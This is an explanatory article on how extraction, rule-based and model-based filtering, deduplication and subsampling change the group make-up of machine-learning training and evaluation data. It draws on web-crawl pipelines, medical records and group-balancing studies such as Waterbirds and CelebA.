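# How subsampling, deduplication and automated filtering change the demographic make-up of training and evaluation data

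## How large datasets are cut down before training and testing

The datasets collected for large machine-learning systems contain far more examples than developers want to use, so developers draw samples, delete duplicates and run automatic filters to remove spam, pornography or garbled text. If one of these steps keeps a larger share of the items written by or featuring one group of people than another, it changes the dataset's demographic make-up, whether or not anyone intended it.

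A model learns from the *training set*, and developers measure its performance on a separate *evaluation set* (or test set). The *raw pool* is the data before a given step removes anything, so each step's output is the next step's raw pool. *Group composition* is the share of a dataset that comes from, depicts or mentions each group of people.

### The path of a web page

Much of the text used to train today's language models comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and shares them for free. Drawing on interviews with its staff, Baack (2024) concluded in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* that the archive is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it. The crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, which makes the sites of digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included, and the content is heavily skewed towards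 English. The data is therefore uneven before anyone filters it. Common Crawl also deliberately keeps hate speech in the archive because some researchers study it, and leaves the cleaning to model builders.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of language models, gives page counts for most of the steps that a web page, such as a recipe on a personal blog, would go through as the dataset is cut down.

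The first step is extraction, in which a program pulls the main text of the recipe out of the HTML and drops the menus, advertisements and links to other posts. In tests of one model-based system, *ReScraper* (2026) reports that extraction removed 58 percent of the tokens, the words and word fragments in which developers count text. How much text remains also depends on the program. *AICC* (2025) applied identical cleaning steps to the output of two extractors and ended with 372 billion tokens from one and 317 billion from the other.

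Rule-based filters come next. A *filter* is an automatic rule or model that keeps or discards each item according to its content or score. The Allen Institute started with 252.6 billion pages. A blocklist of web addresses, aimed at spam and adult sites, removed about 1 percent of them. Length limits removed about 103 billion pages, or 40 percent of the pool, and might well discard a three-line recipe under a large photograph. Rules against pages with too many symbols or too few letters removed another 22 percent, and a rule against internal repetition removed about 13 percent. Filtering cost roughly $11,300 in rented computing. Training on the text costs more, which is a good reason to remove low-quality pages first.

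Then the developers check the language, since they want only English. A *classifier*, a model that sorts items into categories, gives each page a *score* between 0 and 1 for how strongly the page resembles English text. The developers choose a *threshold*, keep the pages that score above it and remove the rest. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists the thresholds that earlier pipelines set for fastText, a popular language classifier. The threshold was 0.50 for Meta's LLaMA model and 0.65 for the RefinedWeb dataset. If half of the recipe's ingredients have Tagalog names and the page scores 0.6, it passes LLaMA's threshold but not RefinedWeb's.

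The choice of filtering rules can greatly affect how many pages are kept. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied two sets of rules to the same 39.1 billion pages. The conventional set kept 12.7 billion. The second set, which dropped five of those rules, loosened three others and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code, kept 34.2 billion. One of the loosened rules had required letters to make up at least 80 percent of a page's characters, and the new minimum was 26 percent.

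Some pipelines add a classifier for harmful content, because a model trained on abuse or pornography may produce more of it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) uses one for what it calls sensitive material.

*Deduplication*, the removal of identical or nearly identical items, makes the next large cut. The crawler may have visited the recipe five times, and other sites may have copied it. A program finds exact copies by computing a short fingerprint (a hash) of each text and looking for matches. In *Olmo 3*, removing exact copies cut the pool from 38.7 billion pages to 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies, such as pages that differ only in a header, left 9.8 billion, and finally removing repeated passages left 9.7 billion. Duplicates waste training time. A model that sees the same passage repeatedly is also more likely to memorise it word for word, which is a problem when the passage contains somebody's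 address or copyrighted text.

The remaining pages go through model-based quality filters and then *subsampling*, which means keeping only part of a dataset, at random or by a rule, to cut costs or balance the data. The Allen Institute trained a classifier to recognise text that resembles a set of good examples, mostly questions with answers and chatbot conversations. It sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality bands. A page's band determined how often it appeared in the training data. In one example from the report, the lowest 40 percent of pages are removed and the top 5 percent appear seven times each. The recipe can therefore pass every filter and still be left out of the training data, or it can appear there seven times.

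By the end of deduplication, about 96 percent of the original pages were gone. Newer pipelines cut at least as heavily. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a collection that started with 245 billion pages and had 97 billion left after exact copies were removed. Further deduplication and filtering then shrank the English and technical part from 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion, a reduction of about 91 percent.

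Reflection removed duplicates before filtering, while the Allen Institute mostly filtered first. The order hardly matters for exact copies, because a rule applied to one page at a time treats identical pages alike. It can matter for near-copies: if deduplication keeps the shorter of two versions of a page and that version then fails a minimum-length rule, both are lost, whereas filtering first would have kept the longer one. Order also matters when the threshold is relative. Reflection kept the best-scoring 45 percent of its English web text, and which pages made that cut depended on what else was still in the pool.

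Test questions can also leak into the training data. Language models are usually evaluated on separate tests, often exam questions, which circulate on the web. A model that was trained on these questions can score well by recall. Reflection therefore compared its training documents with its evaluation items in overlapping runs of 13 tokens, and deleted any training document that contained at least 30 percent of the distinct runs in a single item.

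### The path of a patient record

Medical datasets are much smaller, but they are cut down in similar steps. Suppose a hospital wants a model that predicts which patients will return within 30 days of discharge, and one of its records is for a woman it treated for pneumonia.

Extraction here means pulling her age, diagnoses, blood results and doctors' notes out of the hospital's databases. If the model will read the notes, a language check may exclude those in other languages, and a classifier may discard scanned pages too garbled to use. Rules then limit the study to, for example, adults who stayed at least one night and have certain measurements on file. These rules exclude cases the model isn't meant to predict and records with too little data to learn from. Deduplication looks for patients registered more than once, since the hospital may have registered her twice, once under her maiden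 name. Because most patients do not come back within 30 days, the developers may keep every record of a return and only a random sample of the rest.

The last step is to split the data into training and evaluation sets. Careful developers split by patient and not by visit. Otherwise one of the woman's admissions could land in the training set and another in the evaluation set, and recognising her would raise the model's score. Because the exclusion rules are applied before the split, a patient they exclude appears in neither set. If the hospital later uses the model on such patients, the test results will not show how well it works for them.

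### Author, subject and mention

The statement that a dataset contains less of a group's data can mean at least three things, depending on whether group membership refers to the *author* who wrote or made an item, the *subject* whom it depicts, or a *mention*, where the text names the group or one of its members. In a hospital record, the doctor is the author of the notes, the patient is their subject, and a line on family history mentions the patient's father. A newspaper article about refugees mentions them at length, but its author may never have been one.

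In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) similarly distinguished between the gender of the person speaking, the person spoken to and the person spoken about. They trained a classifier on each and tested it on all three. The classifier for the speaker's gender was right 78 percent of the time on speakers but 47 percent of the time on people spoken about. In these tests, a tool for guessing the gender of a text's writer was therefore poor at guessing the gender of the people the text was about.

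The senses can also move in opposite directions under the same filter. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audits a common way of cleaning collections of captioned images. The method relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image or a text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in space, with related items close together. Each pair's score is the similarity between the embeddings of its image and caption. The researchers set the threshold at 0.243, which keeps the highest-scoring 30 percent of pairs.

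Among image-caption pairs whose captions contained the word "woman" or "women", 61 percent stayed, twice the overall rate. Among pictures with a single face that CLIP's embeddings placed nearest to reference photographs of women, 25 percent stayed. The filter therefore raised women's share of the dataset as measured by caption mentions but slightly lowered it as measured by faces. Some of the gap arises because a search for English words finds English captions, and English captions on all subjects passed at a rate of 48 percent. The face labels are also a model's guesses. Even so, checking only the captions would have given a wrong impression of how the filter changed the pictures.

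### What pipelines record

Most pipelines record none of the three. Lucy and colleagues point out that web crawls carry no consistent information about authors. Hong and colleagues say the same of many large datasets and the people in them, whether authors, people in photographs or patients.

Developers do keep good statistics on other attributes of their data. Reflection labelled its pages by field before cutting any, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* can compare *retention rates*, the share of each group's items that a step keeps. About 35 percent of the mathematical text survived deduplication and filtering, against under 7 percent of general English text. Nobody labelled the pages by the writer's dialect or country, so the report cannot make the same comparison for those groups.

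Li and colleagues were concerned that filtering might distort a dataset without anyone noticing, so they gave every page nine quality scores and a topic, and tracked these through the pipeline. They also measured entropy, which is higher the more evenly the pages are spread across topics. Entropy barely changed, from 4.419 bits after the rule-based filters to 4.417 after deduplication, while the number of pages fell from 34.2 billion to 6.4 billion. But a topic can keep its share of the dataset while the people writing about it change. For example, losing cooking blogs from Lagos while keeping those from London would not affect the entropy if every topic kept the same share.

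Measuring how cutting down a dataset changes its demographic make-up usually means guessing group membership from what each item contains, such as dialect, keywords, a face or a place name. These guesses are called *proxy labels*. Lucy and colleagues took some proxy labels from 10.3 million "about me" pages, where website owners describe themselves. They left out race and gender, which people state less often on these pages and which a program could easily get wrong. Hospital data are easier to check because patient records usually include age and sex. Researchers can then count each group before and after each rule is applied, if someone kept a list of the records the rules removed.

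## What group skew is and how unequal removal produces it

*Group skew* is a difference between the group composition of a dataset and that of a stated *reference population*. The same dataset can be skewed in opposite directions relative to different populations. If women wrote 40 percent of its documents, they are underrepresented relative to a country where half the people are women, but overrepresented relative to a profession where a fifth are.

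### Choosing a reference population

Researchers often call data "representative" without saying of whom. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, traced the word through more than a century of statistics and found meanings ranging from a proportionate match with a population to a looser idea of coverage or inclusion. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) gives examples from published papers. In one, researchers called crop-mapping data representative because the imbalance between crops was typical of the region. In another, researchers took every comment from their source, without filtering by topic, to avoid introducing bias.

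The raw pool is the reference for judging what a particular step did. If a filter keeps 40 percent of every group's items, it adds no skew by this standard, even if the raw pool was 90 percent men. Some algorithms reduce a dataset to what their designers call a "representative set". Chasalow and Levy warn that the phrase means that the subset represents its source dataset, not necessarily anyone outside it.

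The general population, usually as a census counts it, suits claims about a whole country. The *deployment population*, the people who use a finished system or have it used on them, matters more for whether the system will work. The European Union's AI Act takes roughly this view of systems it classes as high-risk, such as tools for screening job applicants. *Article 10*, on the European Commission's website, requires training and testing data to be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and to have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system is meant for.

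Other standards for a dataset's make-up ignore population shares. Chasalow and Levy cite Buolamwini and Raji, who call a dataset "user-representative" if every subgroup of users has an equal share of it, which may mean collecting extra items from small groups. A weaker standard is that each group has enough items for a model to learn from, or for a test to measure, whatever its share.

These standards can give different results for the same data. UK Biobank is a medical research database of about 500,000 volunteers, aged 40 to 69 when they joined between 2006 and 2010. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) found that 94.6 percent of them were white, compared with 94.5 percent of people of that age in the 2001 census and 91.3 percent in the 2011 census. The white share therefore shows almost no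 skew when measured against the 2001 census, but a clear skew against the 2011 census. The close match with 2001 also hides differences among smaller groups. Bangladeshi participants made up 0.05 percent of the database, about a fifth of their share in that census.

Suppose a developer wants to use UK Biobank to build a tool for the NHS Health Check, a check-up programme for adults in England. About 16 percent of the people who have these checks describe themselves as non-white, according to *Modelling a two-stage adult population screen for autosomal dominant familial hypercholesterolaemia*, a study of screening for an inherited form of high cholesterol. In UK Biobank the figure is 5.4 percent. The study used only white British participants from UK Biobank, so its data were more skewed than the full database.

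Equal shares would be even further off, since each of the nine ethnic categories in the census comparison would need about 11 percent. Whether there are enough items depends on the group and the task. UK Biobank has 8,066 Black participants but only 236 Bangladeshi participants. If the developer set aside a fifth of those 236 for testing, a disease that affects one person in 50 would appear in about one of those test records.

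A skewed dataset can still be useful. Fry and colleagues argue that links between an exposure and a disease, such as smoking and cancer, can hold widely even if the participants are unlike the public. But rates among the participants can differ from those of the public. Among people aged 70 to 74, male participants died at a rate 46 percent below the national one and female participants at a rate 56 percent below it, because healthier people tend to volunteer.

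A training set that matches the population does not always give the most accurate model, even when accuracy is averaged over that population. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) showed why in *Representation Matters*. In their model, part of a group's error is proportional to n^−p, where n is the number of training items from that group and p sets how quickly this part falls as n grows. The rest depends on the size of the whole training set or is constant. Extra items therefore help a group most when it has few. For a training set of fixed size, and groups that are equally hard to learn, average error is lowest when each group's share of the training set is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1).

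With p at 0.5, a group that makes up 10 percent of a two-group population should get about 19 percent of the training set. Rolf and colleagues fitted values close to 0.5 in an experiment with pictures of animals and vehicles. In their other datasets the fitted values were mostly much smaller and often differed between groups. The formula does not allow for such differences, so 19 percent is only an illustration. Their experiments better support setting a minimum share for each group. In a set of skin-lesion photographs, average error rose steeply once patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20 percent of the training set, but barely changed across the middle range of shares.

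### How retention rates set the new composition

Measured against the raw pool, the skew a step adds depends only on each group's size before the step and the fraction of it the step keeps. For example, if 1,000 pages in a pool of 10,000 come from one group, and a filter keeps 30 percent of that group's pages and 50 percent of everyone else's, then 300 of the group's pages and 4,500 others remain. The group's share falls from 10 percent to 6.25 percent (300 out of 4,800).

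The general rule follows from the same count. The number of items kept from group g is the pool size times the group's old share times its retention rate. The total number kept is the pool size times the overall retention rate. Dividing the one by the other cancels the pool size:

**new share of g = old share of g × retention rate of g ÷ overall retention rate**

The overall rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by their old shares. Here it is 48 percent, so the group's new share is 10 × 30 ÷ 48, or 6.25 percent. A group's share grows whenever the step keeps a larger fraction of it than of the data as a whole, even if the step discards most of the group's items. In the image collection that Hong and colleagues audited, for example, English captions made up 35.5 percent of the pool. The filter kept 48 percent of them and 30 percent of all pairs, so their share rose to about 57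 percent even though the filter removed more than half of them.

To compare two groups, it is easier to use *odds*, the number of items from one group for each item from the other. The overall rate applies to both groups and cancels out:

**new odds of A to B = old odds of A to B × retention rate of A ÷ retention rate of B**

In the example, the group's odds start at 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 30/50, or 0.6, gives 1 to 15, which is again a share of 6.25 percent. This multiplier, the *retention ratio*, does not depend on the group's initial size, but the change in the group's share does. At the same two rates, a group with half the pool would fall from 50 percent to 37.5 percent, losing a quarter of its share, while the smaller group lost three-eighths. Retention ratios are therefore better for comparing one filter across several datasets.

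The same arithmetic applies when people remove themselves by not taking part. About 8.3 percent of the people UK Biobank invited from the least deprived areas took part, compared with 3.1 percent from the most deprived areas. The ratio of people from the least deprived areas to people from the most deprived areas was therefore about 2.7 times as high among participants as among those invited.

The odds rule can also be used to recover retention rates from before-and-after figures. Hong and colleagues ran photographs containing a single face through Amazon's face-analysis service, which labelled 42.1 percent more faces male than female before filtering and 63.9 percent more after. The odds rose from 1.421 to 1.639, so the filter must have kept faces labelled male at about 1.15 times the rate of faces labelled female. Hong and colleagues put the gap between the two rates at about 3.8 percentage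 points. Only rates of about 29 and 25 percent fit both figures. They call it "exclusion amplification" when a filter keeps a smaller share of a group that was already smaller.

Comparing groups by removal rate can give a very different impression from comparing them by retention rate. If a filter removes 3 percent of one group's pages and 1 percent of another's, a page from the first group is three times as likely to be removed. But the ratio of the retention rates is 97/99, or about 0.98, so the composition of the data hardly changes. If the filter instead keeps 1 percent of the first group's pages and 3 percent of the second's, the odds that a remaining page comes from the first group rather than the second fall by two-thirds.

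Retention ratios multiply over successive steps. If each of three steps keeps 30 percent of the smaller group's pages and 50 percent of the rest, the group's 1,000 pages shrink to 300, then 90, then 27, while the other 9,000 shrink to 1,125. The group's share of the pages falls from 10 percent to about 2.3 percent, although no single step cuts it by as much as half.

This calculation needs each step's rates to be measured on the data left by the previous step. Multiplying rates measured separately on the raw pool can overstate the skew. If two filters penalize the same slang, the first removes most of the pages that use it, and the second may then remove similar shares of both groups' remaining pages.

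Two filters can also skew the same data in opposite directions. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on web sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin. They calculated rates among the sentences that at least one filter had flagged for removal. A list of sexual words flagged 77 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 49 percent of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). A list of slurs flagged 3.5 and 5.7 percent, respectively. The retention ratio, transgender to cisgender, is 0.45 for the sexual-word list and 1.02 for the slur list. The slur list would do little to offset the sexual-word list because it flagged so few sentences from either group. Both ratios would probably be closer to 1 on ordinary web text, most of which no filter flags.

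### Why strict thresholds widen the gap

When a filter removes data based on a score, a small difference in average score between two groups can produce a small or large skew, depending on where developers set the threshold.

In this example, each group's scores form a bell curve with the same spread, and one group's average is lower by 0.3 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). This difference is modest, since a random page from the lower-scoring group would still outscore a random page from the higher-scoring group about 42 percent of the time. The table sets the higher-scoring group's average at 0 and measures thresholds in standard deviations from it.

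| Threshold | Kept from higher-scoring group | Kept from lower-scoring group | Retention ratio | Lower group's new share, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 97.7% | 95.5% | 0.98 | 9.8% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.76 | 7.8% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 9.7% | 0.61 | 6.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.47 | 5.0% |

The ratio falls because the lower-scoring group makes up a smaller share of pages at higher scores. If the groups are of equal size, there are about 1.7 pages from the lower-scoring group for each page from the other at a score of −2, 0.96 at a score of 0, and 0.52 at a score of 2. Raising the threshold therefore removes the range of scores in which the lower-scoring group is best represented.

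The gap in percentage points does not follow the ratio. It is 11.8 points at a threshold of 0 and only 1.2 points at a threshold of 2, because the strict filter keeps so little data. In an audit that reported only the gap in points, the strict filter would appear to affect the groups more equally, even though it changes the composition more.

The pattern depends on how each group's scores are distributed. If the lower-scoring group's scores were also more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1, its retention ratio would be 0.82 at a threshold of 0 but 1.69 at a threshold of 2. A strict filter would keep a larger share of its pages than of the other group's, because more of its pages would have extreme scores, both high and low. Auditors therefore need each group's full score distribution, or at least its retention rate at the threshold in use.

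Filters also score text on different scales, which makes raw gaps hard to compare. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tests 16 filters on texts in African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. It converts scores to standard deviations and reverses the sign for filters where lower scores are better, so a higher number always means a text is more likely to be kept.

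### When unequal retention is a fault

It is easy to go from finding a retention gap to calling the filter biased. That argument has three premises: the filter keeps a smaller share of one group's items than of another's, the two groups' items are equally suitable for the dataset, and a filter that keeps equally suitable items at different rates is biased against the group that loses a larger share.

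Errors in proxy labels can create or conceal a gap in retention rates between groups. Even when the gap is measured correctly, the groups' items may not be equally suitable. Suppose 40 percent of the pages from one country are spam, because spammers have taken over many abandoned websites there, compared with 10 percent from another country. A spam filter that makes no mistakes would still produce a large gap, keeping 60 percent of the first country's pages and 90 percent of the second's.

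A fairer comparison is between the shares of each country's good pages that the filter keeps. This can also reveal unequal treatment by a filter whose overall rates are equal. Suppose another filter removes all the spam but keeps 60 percent of the pages from each country. It has kept every good page from the first country and thrown away a third of the good pages from the second.

However, someone has to decide which pages are good. Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. This makes it hard to defend the flags as a reliable guide to bad text, but it is weaker evidence of bias against particular groups, because an overall figure cannot show whether the filters make more mistakes about one group than another. The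 researchers also deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so 88.5 percent is not an estimate for the web as a whole.

A gap between groups can also disappear when each source is compared separately. Suppose a filter keeps 60 percent of news articles and 20 percent of forum posts, regardless of who wrote them. If one group's text is 80 percent news and 20 percent forum posts, and the other's is the reverse, the filter keeps 52 percent of the first group's text and 28 percent of the second's, although it treats both groups identically within each source. Hong and colleagues made a similar check after finding that their filter kept more data from Western countries than from others. When they repeated the comparison using only English captions, the disparity shrank and some non-Western countries now had high retention rates, but many still had low ones, so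 language accounted for only part of the gap.

Comparing groups within each source can hide a real fault in the filter as well as explain an apparent one. If the forum posts are as useful as the news articles, there is no good reason to keep so few of them, and the group that writes mostly on forums unfairly loses more of its text. Splitting the data by source justifies the filter's results only if a text's source is relevant to whether it is worth keeping.

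A filtering step can change group proportions without using any group labels, as Schelter and Stoyanovich describe in *Taming Technical Bias in Machine Learning Pipelines*. Keeping only patients from certain counties, to make the sample easier to work with, changes the age mix if the counties differ in age. Another step might convert surnames to numbers using a ready-made table and drop records whose surname is missing from it. Rare non-Western names are the most likely to be missing, so the dropped records may belong mostly to people from particular ethnic groups.

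Schelter and Stoyanovich call this *technical bias*, which arises from the operation of the system, as opposed to *pre-existing bias*, which originates in society. By their definition, a filter can be biased without using group membership. People who reserve the word "bias" for deliberate or direct discrimination will object to the term, but they can still accept that the filter changed the proportions.

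The main reply to all these defences is that the composition changes whatever the cause. If the two countries started with equal numbers of pages, the perfect spam filter cuts the first country's share from 50 to 40 percent. Hong and colleagues accept that unequal retention does not prove that group membership caused the removal, but argue that it matters anyway because developers train widely used models on what is left. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested filters meant to remove harmful text and found that they reduced it but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination more under-represented.

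The reply has limits, because spam on hijacked websites may have no connection with the people of the country whose web addresses it uses, in which case deleting it removes nothing of theirs from the dataset. The remedy also depends on the cause. Developers can change a filter that discards good pages from one group, but if the pool had few good pages from that group to begin with, they have to collect more.

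American discrimination law offers a way to decide whether a gap between groups is a fault without first finding its cause. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes a investigation of the lender Upstart. The investigation began in 2020 under an agreement with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the law firm Relman Colfax. The investigators first established that Upstart's model approved Black and white applicants at materially different rates. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, they then looked for another model that predicted about as well with a smaller gap. If such a model exists, the law may require the company to switch to it.

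The doctrine concerns decisions such as lending, but the same reasoning applies to filters. Unequal retention is a fault if another rule or a looser threshold would clean the data about as well and keep the groups at more similar rates. To find out, developers would have to run several filters on the same pool, compare retention by group and train a model on each result. They would also have to decide what counts as "about as well". The Upstart investigators found a model with a smaller gap, but it was somewhat less accurate, and it is unclear whether the law would treat the two models as equivalent. Their search through different combinations of input variables took so long that Upstart had updated its own model before they finished.

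## Subsampling at random, to balance groups, and by score

Random subsampling gives every item in the pool the same chance of being kept, so on average each group keeps its share. Schuller and Ganacim (2026), in *Dataset Pruning from First Principles*, call such a method *unbiased*, meaning that any average measured on the subset, such as a group's share, equals the full dataset's average when averaged over all the subsets the method could produce. But developers usually draw only one subset, and its shares can differ from the pool's by chance. Even if the shares stay the same, each group has fewer items.

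### How random draws lose small groups

Suppose a group makes up a fraction p of a very large pool, and developers draw n items. Each item has a chance of 1 − p of coming from outside the group, so the chance that all of them do is:

**chance that the group vanishes = (1 − p)^n**

If the group is 0.1 percent of the pool and developers draw 1,000 items, the chance that none come from the group is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, even though the expected number is one, which matches the group's share of the pool. Developers would have to draw about 4,600 items to bring that chance below 1 percent. The formula is also close for smaller pools. If 10 items out of 10,000 come from the group, a draw of 1,000 contains none of them about 35 percent of the time.

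When a pool has many small groups, a random draw will almost certainly miss some of them. With 100 groups of 0.1 percent each, a draw of 1,000 misses 37 groups on average. *Towards Faithful Data Selection* (2026) analyses an extreme case in which there are as many rare subpopulations as training examples, so many appear once or never. It proves that such data can contain a good small subset that no selection method can reliably find, even with unlimited computing power.

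Random subsampling can also leave a group with too few items to learn from. With an exponent of 0.5 in the formula from Rolf and colleagues, part of a group's error is proportional to one over the square root of its number of training items. If a pool has 10,000 items from one group and 100 from another, keeping a random tenth multiplies this part of the error by about 3.2 for both groups. But this part rises from 0.01 to 0.03 for the large group and from 0.1 to 0.32 for the small one, so the small group's error increases by ten times as much. The formula also assumes a minimum number of items per group, and the small group's remaining 10 may be too few for it to apply.

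The standard demonstration uses Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training images that researchers made by pasting photographs of birds onto other backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. About 95 percent of each kind appear on the matching background, so a model can do well by recognising water and ignoring the bird. The background is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. Only 56 images show waterbirds on land, and 184 show landbirds on water.

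Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, trained models on random subsets of these images. They measured average accuracy and *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model classified worst. With 60 percent of the images, average accuracy was 97.3 percent and worst-group accuracy was 67.3 percent. With 10 percent, average accuracy was still 95.3 percent, but worst-group accuracy fell to 40.5 percent. With 5 percent, average accuracy was again 95.3 percent and worst-group accuracy was 44.7 percent, a small rise that is probably noise.

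The researchers kept the number of training steps fixed, so models trained on smaller subsets did not get less training. They drew equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds where possible, so a 5 percent subset would contain only about six waterbirds on land and six landbirds on water. Average accuracy hides the damage to these two groups because it weights each group by its share of the original training set. Together they make up 5 percent of that set, so a model could misclassify all their images and still average 95 percent.

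Random selection can still be a sensible choice. Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025) note in *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* that it takes almost no computation and is often competitive with more elaborate methods on large datasets, where many items are redundant. They say it tends to do worse than those methods when developers discard more than about 90 percent of the data.

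### Discarding data to balance groups

Developers who know each item's group can deliberately subsample groups at different rates. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) describes the usual procedure, which is to keep every training item in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.

The smallest group then determines the size of the whole dataset. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested group balancing on four datasets in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Each group combines a *class* (the answer the model has to predict) with another attribute. The table gives the number of items left after balancing, and worst-group accuracy in percent for three ways of preparing the data.

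| Dataset | Class and attribute | Items left after balancing groups | All data | Balanced groups | Balanced classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or not; gender | 5,548 of 162,770 | 79.7 | 85.6 | 79.9 |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not; mentions an identity | 50,924 of 269,038 | 61.3 | 71.8 | 51.2 |
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird; background | 224 of 4,795 | 85.5 | 89.1 | 82.4 |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences; negation | 9,126 of 206,175 | 67.6 | 68.9 | 64.9 |

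Only the first two datasets have groups that involve people. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, labelled by gender. CivilComments contains online comments, and this version has a single yes-or-no label for whether a comment mentions any of eight categories of gender, sexuality, race or religion. The label doesn't identify who wrote the comment. A model could also do badly on comments about Muslims and well on comments about men, and the combined score would not show the difference. The backgrounds in Waterbirds and words such as "never" in MultiNLI are only substitutes for demographic groups.

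Balancing groups raised worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, although the gain on MultiNLI was about as large as the variation between runs. The models had already been trained on large general collections of images or text, so they did not have to learn general visual features from the few hundred bird images left after balancing.

Throwing away data normally makes a model worse, but it can reduce error on the group where the model does worst. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains this using *maximum-margin* classifiers, which put a straight boundary between two classes, as far as possible from the nearest training example on either side. Linear models trained in the usual way tend towards this boundary if the classes can be separated perfectly. Its position depends only on the examples closest to it, and a large class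 has more extreme examples than a small one.

For example, suppose each item is a single number. One class has 10,000 items centred on −3.5 and the other has 100 centred on 3.5, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The highest item in the large class is typically about 0.35, and the lowest in the small class about 1. The boundary is midway between them, at about 0.67, which is too close to the small class. About one in 430 new items from that class will fall on the wrong side.

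If the developers keep only 100 items from the large class, its highest item will typically be at about −1. The boundary then moves to 0, which lowers the small class's error rate to about one in 4,300 but raises the large class's error rate to the same level, from about one in 66,000.

When the imbalance is between groups inside each class, the boundary tilts instead of shifting. Because few waterbirds appear on land, the model gives weight to the background. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that if the data have long enough tails, the boundary approaches the one that would be best if the small groups did not exist. If values are spread evenly between fixed limits, even a small sample comes close to those limits, and discarding data does not help. The proofs cover simple linear models and groups whose distributions have the same shape, so they may explain only part of what happens in a large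 network. However, the main features that a network extracted from Waterbirds did have tails.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also report that balancing raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 36 to 83 percent but lowered average accuracy from 95 to 91 percent. On Waterbirds, it improved both. However, they balanced the data only to retrain the last layer of a network that had already learned from the full training set. Developers who delete the surplus examples before any training might get a different result.

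Idrissi and colleagues started from a much higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 79.7 percent when training on all the data. This is probably because they tried 50 combinations of settings and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set, which also requires group labels. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy after balancing was 10.4 points lower on average across the four datasets.

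Balancing groups by subsampling may discard too much data when one group is very small. Balancing UK Biobank across the nine ethnic categories in its census comparison would leave at most 2,124 of its roughly 500,000 participants, because only 236 are Bangladeshi.

Developers without group labels can balance the classes instead, but this sometimes harms the group they want to help. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) explain why in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. The Waterbirds dataset has 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds. Removing landbirds to equalize the classes cut the number pictured on water from 184 to about 56, and worst-group accuracy fell. In CelebA, the scarce group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class, so balancing the classes kept all 1,387 of them and raised their share of the dataset from 0.9 to 2.9 percent. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose in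 this study but barely changed in tests by Idrissi and colleagues.

An alternative to discarding data is to keep everything and show the model items from the small class more often. LaBonte and colleagues found that on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy then collapsed during long training runs. They think the model overfitted to the few minority examples it saw repeatedly. Removing some of the large class and repeating the small class less did better than either method alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that the choice between discarding, repeating and weighting greatly affected worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. Average accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who measured only the average would have no reason to prefer one method.

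The effect of balancing also depends on which groups developers balance. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) resampled several datasets, including CelebA and CivilComments, by different groupings. Resampling by some of these groupings reduced worst-group accuracy and widened the gap between the best and worst groups.

Sampling equal numbers from the right groups may not be enough to remove accuracy gaps between them. In *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026) compressed datasets, including face photographs with protected attributes, into small synthetic sets. Equalising group sizes did not remove the accuracy gaps, because the features that predict the right answer differed between groups. Their method generates new items rather than selecting existing ones, so this is only indirect evidence about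 subsampling.

### How scores measure difficulty and distance

A third approach is to try to keep the most useful items. A *coreset* is a small subset chosen so that a model trained on it performs nearly as well as one trained on the whole dataset. In *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026), removing a quarter of the data cut the time for each pass through it by about 32 percent and the energy by 29 percent, not counting the time and energy used to choose the coreset.

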